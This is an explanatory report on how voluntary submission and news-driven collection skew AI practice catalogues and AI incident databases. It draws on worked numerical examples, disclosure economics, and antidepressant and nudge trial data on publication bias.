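# Selection bias in voluntary repositories of AI practices and incidents

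## What are these repositories, and how does an entry get into one?

Public catalogues about AI safety come in two kinds. A practice repository collects tools, methods and examples meant to make AI trustworthy, and their makers usually write the descriptions. An incident database records events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Policymakers consult both to learn what works and what goes wrong.

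Most entries exist because somebody chose to submit or publish something, and people do not choose at random. A company submits a tool it is proud of, and a newspaper covers a crash it has a photograph of. The recorded cases therefore differ systematically from the full set of cases, an error statisticians call selection bias.

The *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is a practice repository run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its "tools" include software and technical documentation, but also governance guidelines, sector codes of conduct and staff training programmes. A typical technical entry is an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub that, for example, checks a model for bias or helps explain its outputs. Labels give the tool's purpose, the stage of development it suits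 and its intended users.

Incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of reported AI harms, concerns Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm that reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors on 9 April 2026. Each incident entry is based on one or more source documents, such as news articles or court papers. An editor writes a short title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, then tags who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which product was involved. The archive holds publicly documented allegations, which its editors do not adjudicate (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

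The AI Incident Database (AIID) had reached Incident 1618 at the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), and its *Large language model developers* page has since listed an Incident 1783. These numbers are slightly higher than the true count because editors retire duplicates. AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) is an independent repository with a broader remit. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" in September 2024 (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*). The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is by far the largest, with about 18,935 entries in November 2026. Its total includes both harms that happened and dangers that might lead to harm. In spring 2026, such dangers made up more than a third of the total.

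### Three routes in

A maker can submit its own work, a third party can submit someone else's, or software can collect entries without any submission. Calling all of these "voluntary reporting" hides who chose the entries.

Self-submission matters most for practices. Anyone who builds a tool can submit it to the OECD catalogue, where OECD staff vet it. Developers have an obvious reason to submit, since a listing is free publicity. But a company has reason not to report its own incidents, because doing so brings bad press and perhaps a lawsuit.

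The AIID and AIAAIC rely on third parties. AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* is a web form open to anyone, and reviewers check the submissions. The AIID also takes submissions from the public, mostly of news articles, but its founding collection was assembled before anyone submitted anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant took key words from links that two researchers had gathered, used them in a series of Google searches, and opened the promising results on the first three pages. An event that no journalist or researcher had written up could not enter that way, and the AIID's founders accordingly described the contents as "public incidents". *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "citizen reporting" for reports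 by the public, journalists and watchdogs, and "voluntary reporting" for schemes that permit and encourage people to report, often under set guidelines.

In AIM, by contrast, software pulls news about AI from a commercial monitoring service, and language models sort the stories into incidents, hazards and everything else. Nobody submits an entry. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes open submission only as a feature under development. AIM is therefore a media monitor, so it isn't evidence of how well voluntary submission works.

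When entries are collected automatically, submitters no longer choose what goes in, but other people's choices still affect it. For AIM, those people are news editors. The OECD catalogue also has an automatic route, in which a program retrieves from GitHub only the AI projects that rank high on forks and stars (roughly, the copies and bookmarks other programmers have made). The OECD gives the cut-off as the top 10% in one place and the top 1% in another. Either cut-off excludes a sound tool that few people noticed.

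### Why a list gives no rate

Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias that arises when failures drop out of view and only what lasted is counted. The OECD's catalogue is slightly prone to it because the OECD removes any initiative that goes two years without an update. The rule is sensible, but it means that someone who browses the catalogue to learn how tools fare will find few abandoned ones.

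For incidents, two further terms do most of the work. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm: conversations held, miles driven, loan applications scored. Reporting probability is the chance that an event of a given kind ends up in a given repository. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes both of these with the thing people want to know, which is how often harm occurs per use. As a formula:

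recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Suppose a database gains 50 chatbot entries in one year and 100 in the next. Chatbots may have become twice as harmful, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have become twice as likely to report the harm. Use may also have quadrupled while harm per conversation halved, so that the count doubled even though chatbots became safer. The count depends on the amount of use, the harm per conversation and the share of harm that gets reported, and none of these can be worked out from the count alone.

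The probability that an incident is reported can jump for reasons unrelated to AI. Between May and July 2026 the AIID added 148 incidents, at least fifteen of them about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Election deepfakes there had caught the attention of Atherton, an AIID editor, who then worked backwards through the local press. The entries are real and improve the record, but the cluster came from his closer search, and he warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place.

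The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Because the denominator is news coverage, a busy season of product launches would lower that share even if harm stayed the same.

MIT researchers, who classify the AIID's reports by type and severity of harm, accept that some sampling bias is inevitable when reporting is voluntary. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure, and not to treat a lack of records for a country or sector as evidence that it has had no incidents. A list can supply a minimum count, because if it holds forty separate, genuine cases of some harm, at least forty happened.

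### Six filters between a harm and a record

A repository's count is a minimum, and how far it falls below the true number of incidents depends on what is lost before entry. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to reach a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Below is an invented example of an incident that fails at each filter.

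Someone has to detect an incident before it can be reported. For example, a hospital's triage model might rank patients with an uncommon heart condition slightly too low, so that they wait forty minutes longer than they should and a few of them do worse. Nobody might notice, because the difference is within the normal variation in outcomes.

*Attribution.* A family loses its housing benefit because a scoring model flagged the application and a clerk clicked "confirm". The letter gives an incomplete file as the reason, and the family blames a careless clerk.

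*Recording.* A man asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can safely take, follows the wrong answer, has a frightening night and recovers. He knows what happened, but he never sees a doctor and the app deletes conversations after thirty days, so neither a medical record nor a chat log remains.

*Disclosure.* A bank discovers that its fraud model has been freezing the accounts of customers with foreign surnames and describes the problem in an internal memo. The bank pays the customers who complained, they sign confidentiality agreements, and the bank does not share the memo outside the company.

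*Capture.* A weekly paper in rural Paraguay reports, in Guaraní, that forty smallholders lost a harvest after following a crop-advice app. The story is public, but none of the AIID's contributors reads it, and AIM's news feed does not carry the paper.

Under the AIID's rules, an outage counts as an incident only if it caused documented, consequential harm. For example, if an AI tutoring service crashed the night before national exams and a parent submitted a local radio story about it, the editors would reject the submission without documented harm of that kind.

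The losses compound from one filter to the next. The incidents and pass rates in the table are invented. Each pass rate is the share of incidents reaching a filter that get through it.

| Filter | Share that passes | Left from 10,000 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | 50% | 2,500 |
| Recording | 60% | 1,500 |
| Disclosure | 30% | 450 |
| Capture | 40% | 180 |
| Scope | 80% | 144 |

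No single rate looks extreme, yet the database ends up with 1.44% of the harms. Even if each filter let 80% through, only about 26% of the harms would reach the database. The people who run the database can do little about this. If they caught every public report, they would have 360 entries instead of 144, because 9,550 of the harms never became public.

The share of incidents that enter the database is low, and it also varies, so entry counts are a poor way to compare kinds of harm or one year with the next. Mengesha and colleagues give two examples of favoured cases, a fatal autonomous-vehicle crash that a regulator investigates and an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral. Their example of a disfavoured case is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes and that the lender replaces before anyone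 has named the pattern. If the crash has a 95% chance of passing each filter, its overall chance of inclusion is 74%, compared with 1.44% for the postcode case at the rates in the table. If the two kinds of harm were equally common, the database would hold about 51 crashes for every postcode case, and a reader who ranked risks by number of entries would get the order badly wrong.

### What counts as an "AI incident"

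Scope is the only one of the six filters that the people who run a database set on purpose, by choosing a definition of an incident. Their definitions differ, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025. Their working definition covers both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

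The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. In practice, a system played a part if the same harm would probably not have happened without it.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

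*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public", amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or might cause harm. A harm that stays private is missing from the AIID, but it doesn't count as an incident under AIAAIC's definition, so it is easy to overlook when checking that repository for gaps.

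Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to transfer his savings, but a bank employee stops the transfer. For the AIID this is an incident, because an outside intervention prevented the harm. Under the OECD's definitions it is most naturally a hazard, because no money moved. AIAAIC's wording would cover it if it became public. Atherton and McGregor illustrate the AIID's rule with a robot that starts to move dangerously. If a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't, so a safeguard that works as designed usually produces no entry.

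The databases also differ on forecasts. In November 2026 AIM listed as a hazard a warning from the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency that AI might eliminate around 800,000 jobs there over fifteen years. The AIID's editors exclude forecasts by default. They also keep demonstrated weaknesses separate from incidents. When researchers showed that slight changes to a street sign could fool image-recognition software, the editors classed the finding as an "issue" because nobody had yet exploited it.

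Incidents are hard to classify when AI is the reason for an activity but another part of the activity does the damage. AIAAIC has an entry on smog from the gas turbines that power a data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Agarwal and Nene object that this is not an AI incident because no AI application produced the smog. They are right under the AIID's rules, which require AI to help produce the harmful event and not merely be the industry in which it occurs. The objection is much weaker under the OECD's wording, since "development" can lead "indirectly" to environmental harm. AIM has listed Norway's restrictions on new data centres as a hazard because of the centres' electricity use. Legislators have mostly used narrower definitions than any of these three, limited to serious or critical events.

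People who agree on what an incident is can still disagree on how many there were. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count one incident or many when the same failure recurs or one failure reaches many people. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart, and the AIID gave each crash its own entry. It has a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images.

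## Who submits tools and practices to the catalogues, and who checks them?

A tool usually enters a catalogue once somebody submits it and the host accepts it. By comparison, a harm can be filtered out at any of six stages before it reaches a public database.

### How the OECD takes an entry

To submit a tool to the OECD's catalogue, a person writes a description of up to 80 words, gives the tool's background and objectives, supplies at least one link, picks categories and states their relation to the tool. The form has no field for test results. Twice a year the OECD, with help from its business, civil society and trade union advisory bodies, encourages organisations to add new tools and update old ones.

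Software also pulls some projects from GitHub. ChatGPT fills in labels such as the tool's purpose and intended users, and people review the labels later. Partner institutions pass on parts of their own collections too. Khullar, in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, describes a feed from a British standards project that supplies published AI standards but not those still in development.

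The OECD gives two accounts of its vetting. In its explanation of the catalogue, it says that the Secretariat, its permanent office, vets submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity". In the footer of the same page, it says that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed" by the OECD or its member countries. In a separate set of disclosures, the OECD gives an account closer to the one in the footer, saying that it asks contributors to verify their own information and does not independently verify whether it is accurate, complete or valid.

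The accounts are compatible if "vetting" means editorial screening. A reviewer can check that the link works, that the entry describes a tool and that the text doesn't read like an advertisement, all without running the software. The OECD describes no step that tests whether a tool works. A bias checker that missed nine in ten biased models could pass this screening if its maker accurately described its purpose.

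Users can later add evidence by submitting a "use case", an account of their experience with a tool. On its form, the OECD asks users whether they tried other tools and how this one compares. The comparison is useful, but the catalogue includes it only if a user volunteers it.

### Who is in the catalogue?

On 17 July 2025 the catalogue held 938 tools, including 24 trust marks, which are schemes that certify an AI system or an organisation as trustworthy. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted all the tools by purpose but not by submitter, and the public listing doesn't show who submitted them.

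The top twenty entries in the OECD's listing on 29 August 2026 give a rough idea of who the makers are. They are recent and not a random sample, so they are a poor guide to older entries. Ten are tagged with a single country: two each for the United States and Australia, and one each for Colombia, France, Greece, Ireland, Norway and Spain. Five are tagged "International", one has several tags and four have none. China appears only in the entry with several tags, and no other Asian country or any African country appears.

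Three of the twenty are government platforms, two Australian and one Spanish. Three belong to Amazon or Salesforce, a business software company, and one comes from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. The short descriptions of the other thirteen don't name a maker, though many appear to be commercial products or open-source projects.

The screening for relevance also seems loose, since some entries are not obvious tools for making AI trustworthy. Amazon Nova Premier is an AI model, and its description covers an evaluation under Amazon's own safety framework. FlowMS analyses water meters to save water in Amazon's buildings.

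Eight of the twenty entries went up on one day, 3 June 2026. Six days earlier, the OECD had launched a new version of its Hiroshima reporting framework, under which companies describe how they manage AI risks. It also linked the framework to the catalogue so that reporting companies could contribute tools. The eight include the Salesforce entry and Fuel iX, a platform from the Canadian telecoms company TELUS. Both companies file Hiroshima reports. The most likely explanation is that reporting companies uploaded a batch. If so, a change to a different OECD scheme led to two fifths of these recent entries.

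This matters to anyone who uses the catalogue to judge the state of the field. Papademas and colleagues found that transparency was the most common aim of the tools, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental impact. Educational tools were the rarest type, and they infer from this that many companies may not be investing in training their staff in AI ethics. But a company that trains its own staff has no product to promote, so it has little reason to submit anything, and the automatic route from GitHub adds only technical tools. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that the catalogue's inclusion criteria and possible selection biases limit their results. The EU also keeps a separate collection only for training practices, which probably includes some of the training that seems to be missing.

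### Acceptance as advertising

Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and audits, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its tools and listed five, including its bias audits, as "the approved tools". Carruthers (2023), writing for the British AI testing company Advai, was "proud to announce" that a UK government portfolio had taken eight of the company's use cases.

Neither company said anything false, since OECD staff do accept or reject submissions and a listed tool has in some sense been approved. But a customer who sees "approved" next to the name of an intergovernmental body will probably assume that somebody tested the product. The vendor's announcement leaves out the statement on the OECD's website that inclusion is neither an endorsement nor a recommendation. The vendor therefore gets most of the value of an endorsement without the OECD formally giving one.

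### The British, EU and Hiroshima collections

Three other official collections also depend on organisations describing their own work. Their hosts check different things before publication, and each host disclaims endorsement.

| Collection | Check before publication | What the host disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| UK portfolio of AI assurance techniques | Relevance to AI assurance, trustworthiness and the government's AI principles | Endorsement of the technique or the organisation |
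| EU repository of AI literacy practices | "Minimum criteria of transparency and reliability" | Endorsement, evaluation, and any presumption that copying a practice satisfies the law |
| Company reports under the Hiroshima framework | None | Endorsement, certification, and responsibility for accuracy |

The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from the UK government's technology department (DSIT), dates from June 2023. It is a set of case studies in "assurance", which means checking that an AI system meets standards and communicating the result. The government built it with techUK, a trade association for technology companies. techUK gathered early entries through a survey, *AI Assurance case studies*, and contributors learned that officials would screen their answers for relevance.

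The portfolio had 75 entries in November 2026. The government website's technical page for them, *Document type*, shows ten as examples. Eight come from six vendors, including three from FairNow. The other two come from the Food Standards Agency and the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body. None comes from a large AI developer. Vendors tend to write the accounts of their work for customers, as in Qualitest's entry about its work for NHS England, the English health service.

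The British entries do have a heading for the limitations of the approach, which the OECD's form lacks. Under that heading, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* states that its method needs a lot of expertise and relies on suppliers who may be reluctant to share information with the government. This is useful to readers, even though the people who devised the method wrote it.

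The EU's repository grew out of the AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff have enough "AI literacy" to work with them. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, used a survey to collect examples of how organisations were doing this. According to the Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025), the first examples came from members of the AI Pact, a group of organisations that had made voluntary pledges about the Act, so the first contributors had volunteered for both the pact and the survey.

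In April 2025, when it had a little over twenty practices, the European Commission opened its survey to all organisations "to ensure a wider representation". Its *New survey to gather practices for the AI literacy living repository* (2025) asked small companies and public bodies in particular to contribute. The total had passed 40 by the time the Commission published *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*. In November 2026 the first ten entries on the Commission's alphabetical list were still mostly from companies, including Booking.com and the insurer Generali. All ten summaries describe the training from the organisation's side, and none quotes anyone who took it. The AI Office sorted the early entries into practices that were fully implemented, partly rolled out or planned, so an organisation could be listed for training it had not yet given.

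A July 2026 amendment softened the literacy duty and required the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). If the Commission takes those examples from the repository, the practices that volunteers chose to submit will influence what regulators regard as adequate.

The Hiroshima reports cover whole organisations. In 2023 the G7, then chaired by Japan, launched the process that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD has collected reports on how organisations follow the code since February 2025. The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions on subjects such as risk identification and information security, according to Brookings, an American think tank.

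By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in both years. No Chinese company has reported, nor have Meta or xAI. Fayston Preparatory School, in Korea, has reported twice.

The number of reports from each country follows the organisers' efforts. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine reports in 2025 and eight in 2026. France supplied none in 2025 and ten, the most of any country, in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new version in Paris. Risk management at French companies is very unlikely to have changed that much in a year. The AIID's cluster of Kosovo incidents similarly arose because somebody started looking there.

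According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), reviewers found the first round of reports high-level, inconsistent in scope and difficult to compare or verify, and a company could file a report without naming any AI risk it faced. The same paper describes the 2026 version as an improvement. The OECD doesn't screen the reports, but it analyses them for policymakers. Its *How are AI developers managing risks?* drew on 20 submissions from the first round. Unverified statements can therefore appear as findings in an official working paper.

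### What happened when outsiders checked

In the best-known outside check, *Risky Analysis* (2023), Kaye and Dixon reviewed AI governance tools that governments and multilateral bodies had published or promoted. The study, for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, looked for three measures that researchers had criticised when people used them outside their proper setting. Two were SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The third was the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which treats it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female ones, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the threshold. The 80% threshold has no particular meaning for a credit model in another country.

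More than 38% of the tools, or seven of the 18 that VentureBeat says were in the sample, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the three. Kaye and Dixon also found at least twelve items in the OECD's catalogue with the same problem, and argued that hosts of such catalogues have a duty to act as gatekeepers. Both belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss as hostile.

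VentureBeat reported that more than a third of the tools included "faulty fixes", which overstates the evidence. A guide that merely mentions SHAP meets the criterion, as does software that relies on it for every explanation. The percentage is also a weak estimate for the whole field, because it comes from 18 tools chosen to span countries and organisations. The evidence supports a narrower finding, that official bodies were passing on methods that had drawn published objections and the OECD's review process had not stopped it.

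In a later review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 226 tools from the research literature and looked for any sign that the makers had checked the tools' usability or effectiveness. They found one for 82 tools, or 36.3%. (The paper puts the remainder at 151, but its own total and percentages imply 144.) The review counted even hypothetical case studies and tests of whether the code ran, so the share of tools with evidence from real use must be lower.

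Their figure does not transfer directly to the OECD's catalogue, because Kuehnert and colleagues searched academic databases and earlier reviews. Academic authors usually have to get past referees, who may ask for evidence, while a vendor filling in the OECD's form faces no such demand. The catalogue's share is therefore probably below 36%, though this is a guess. Kuehnert and colleagues partly defend the untested tools, noting that experts built some of them in consultation with the relevant groups and may have felt no need to validate them separately.

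### Why silence doesn't expose the bad tools

Economists have argued that voluntary disclosure should work much better than this. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that sellers may reveal their quality without being forced to, because buyers will think badly of a seller who keeps quiet.

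Five hypothetical vendors have tools with true quality scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each vendor knows its score and can publish it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Buyers value a tool at its published score or, if its vendor is silent, at the average true score of all the silent vendors' tools. Each vendor wants the highest valuation it can get.

| Scores still silent | Value buyers put on silence | Who gains by publishing |
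|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

If no vendor publishes, buyers assume each is at 50, so the two best vendors do better by publishing. The average of the remaining silent vendors is then 30, so the vendor at 50 also does better by publishing, and the same reasoning applies to the next vendor down. In the end only the worst vendor has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers know that the silent vendor is the worst one. Economists call this unravelling. If it happened in practice, a voluntary catalogue would be as informative as a compulsory one.

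This argument depends on publishing being free. Suppose that proving a score costs the equivalent of 15 points. The vendor at 30 would keep quiet, because it would net 15 by publishing and 20 by staying silent. At a cost of 25 points, the vendor at 50 would also keep quiet, since it would net 25 by publishing and buyers assume a score of 30 for vendors that don't publish. Buyers then can't tell the mediocre tools from the terrible ones, because neither group publishes. Filling in the OECD's form costs almost nothing, but a credible trial or an independent audit is expensive. Even a Hiroshima report requires a company to confirm that it has obtained all its internal authorisations.

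A more serious problem is that vendors can exaggerate. In the model, vendors can stay silent but can't publish anything false. If nobody verifies an 80-word description, though, the vendor at 10 can write the same text as the vendor at 90, so all five submit. Buyers who can't tell the descriptions apart value each tool at 50, so the worst vendor gains 40 points and the best loses 40. The best vendor can't show its advantage inside the catalogue, and buyers learn nothing about quality from a listing.

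The argument also depends on buyers being suspicious. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or withhold it, but could not misstate it. The second player then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accurate guesses, and informed players earned more for high ones. Players with high numbers tended to reveal them, and players with low numbers often didn't. Withholding low numbers earned them more because guessers were not suspicious enough and, on average, assumed that a hidden number was higher than it really was. Guessers improved when they learned the true number after every round.

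With buyers like that, who go on assuming 50 whenever a vendor is silent, the vendors at 30 and 10 gain 20 and 40 points by saying nothing. Someone choosing tools from a catalogue also rarely gets the feedback that helped the players in the laboratory, because they seldom find out how good the unlisted tools were. (What the missing bad results do to apparent success rates is a separate problem.)

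Even a suspicious reader can't draw conclusions from a vendor's silence without knowing that the vendor had something to submit. The guesser in the laboratory game knew there was a number to show, but a person browsing the OECD's catalogue has no list of the vendors who could have submitted a tool and didn't.

The Hiroshima framework came close to providing such a list. When it launched the new version in May 2026, the OECD (2026) listed 55 organisations that had promised to report under it. By 30 November, 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's site. Amazon, SoftBank, Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando were among the 35 that did not. Some may just be late, because the OECD accepts reports all year round, although only those that arrived by 1 September count towards the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*'s next review. Meta and xAI never promised to report, so they are not counted among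 the 35.

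## How does the absence of failures distort a catalogue of good practice?

When a company promises a Hiroshima report and doesn't file one, anyone can see that it's missing, but an unreported failure leaves no visible gap. If a bank tries a new way of auditing its credit model, learns nothing from it and goes back to the old way, nobody is waiting for an account, and nobody at the bank has much reason to write one.

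Most failures are probably missing from catalogues because nobody submits them. Others get in and drop out later, when the maker stops maintaining the tool or the host clears out old entries. Some stay in but look like successes. For example, a pilot project that didn't reduce errors but that staff enjoyed can become an entirely accurate entry about staff engagement.

### How much the missing failures matter

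Suppose 1,000 organisations try the same practice and it works for 30% of them. If 20% of the 300 successful organisations submit an account and 1% of the other 700 do, the catalogue will hold 60 successes and 7 failures. A reader who counts entries will conclude that the practice works about 90% of the time.

Suppose organisations are 20 times as likely to submit a success to a catalogue as a failure. A practice that works for 60% of organisations might then appear as 120 successes and 4 failures, a success rate of 97%. A practice that works for only 30% would appear to succeed 90% of the time, just seven percentage points less. Even a practice that fails nine times in ten would appear to succeed 69% of the time.

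| True success rate | Successes listed | Failures listed | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| 30% | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| 60% | 120 | 4 | 97% |
| 90% | 180 | 1 | 99% |

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning successes per failure:

apparent odds = true odds × (share of successes submitted ÷ share of failures submitted)

In the example, successes are 20 times as likely to be submitted as failures, so the true odds of 300 to 700 (0.43) become 60 to 7 (8.6) in the catalogue. A reader who knew the figure of 20 could divide the catalogue's odds by it and recover the true success rate of 30%, but in practice nobody knows it. The same 60 and 7 entries would imply a true rate of 63% if successes were only five times as likely to be submitted, and 15% if they were fifty times as likely.

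The better practice keeps its higher rank in the table only because both practices have the same submission rates. Suppose instead that the organisations using the 60% practice are mostly public bodies, which report 5% of their failures. The catalogue would then list 120 successes and 20 failures for it, an apparent success rate of 86%, and would rank it below the practice that works half as often.

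Rewriting failures as successes also has a large effect, because organisations submit so few failures. If five of the seven organisations that submitted a failure of the 30% practice had described it as a success, its apparent success rate would be 65 out of 67, or 97%, the same as that of the practice that works twice as often.

Missing failures also make risky practices look better than they are. Suppose one practice always cuts a company's error rate by 1 percentage point, and another cuts it by 5 points half the time and raises it by 3 points the other half. Both cut the rate by 1 point on average, but if only the good results reach the catalogue, the risky practice looks five times as good. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) described the same problem in business advice, reporting on research by the management scholar Jerker Denrell. Companies with bad strategies close or change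 course, so evidence about those strategies becomes scarce. Managers who copy the visible successes may be taking the same risks that ruined other people's careers.

### What happens to AI tools after launch

Nobody seems to have counted the organisations that tried a catalogued AI tool and then gave it up. Abandoned open-source software is easier to count because its code usually stays public after its makers lose interest.

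Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, searched GitHub for tools that detect or reduce bias in AI models and found about 60 (the paper gives 50, 61 and 62 in different places). They sorted these tools into active, inactive and archived, using a classifier trained on 1,003 other projects that earlier researchers had labelled. "Inactive" typically meant that the maintainers had declared the project over and little had happened for two years. They found that 53% of the fairness tools became inactive within their first three years. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), only 20 of 62 fairness projects on GitHub were actively maintained.

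These figures may understate how many tools become inactive, since Mim and colleagues kept only the top ten search results for each keyword, which excluded most obscure projects. But an inactive project hasn't necessarily failed. Some tools are finished, and others accompanied an academic paper and had served their purpose once it was published. Maintenance still matters to someone choosing a tool, because a bias checker written for the classifiers of 2019 may be sound but useless for a language model.

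The OECD removes entries from its catalogue after two years without an update. These removed entries are the closest the catalogue has to a record of failure. A public list of them, with dates, would let anyone work out how long tools last.

There is little evidence about the results of the tools that survive. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) covered 37 publications discussing evaluations of such tools. Most of the evaluations examined usability, roughly whether developers could work with the tool, and neglected whether using it changed the AI they built. The OECD's data on trust marks have a similar gap. Papademas and colleagues tabulated the benefits that these schemes claimed to deliver.

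A maker who never measured the outcome has no bad result to hide, so even the entry for a useless tool can be honest.

### The antidepressant trials

A researcher needs a complete list of attempts to measure how much missing failures distort a record. Drug regulation provides one, because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the disappointing ones.

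*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) covers 74 FDA-reviewed trials of twelve antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all. Turner and colleagues searched the medical literature for papers on these trials and compared each paper's conclusion with the FDA's.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
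|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. Unpublished trials and rewritten ones contributed about equally to this gap. If the 14 published trials with poor results had all been reported accurately, 37 of the 51 papers (73%) would have been positive. Rewriting 11 of those 14 as positive accounts for the rest of the rise to 94%.

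The published trials also made the drugs look more effective. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the excess for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* shows how researchers made failed trials look successful. It covers 105 trials, including the original 74, and classifies the papers somewhat differently. In ten cases the authors left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the trial's main outcome with a more favourable secondary one. In another five they reported the poor result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. Nobody could have identified the first ten as failures without the FDA's files.

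A study of "nudges" is closer to office practices than drug trials are. Nudges are small changes, such as rewording a letter, that government teams use to get more people to do something. *RCTs to scale*, by DellaVigna and Linos, covers all 126 trials run by two of the largest nudge teams in the United States, involving 23 million people. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those in the complete record raised it by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small trials, explains about 70% of the gap, and that differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the rest.

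### What trial registration changed

Medicine's main remedy was registration, which means listing a trial and its main outcome in a public register before anyone knows the result. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would require it, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory for many trials.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials, all funded by a US government institute, of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

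Trials this large nearly always get published, so unpublished failures can't explain much of the change. Kaplan and Irvin think the main reason is that researchers could no longer choose their headline result after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers could previously have made the headline result. Tougher comparisons don't explain the fall either, since placebo controls were about equally common in both periods. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and the later drugs may have been worse, as approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998.

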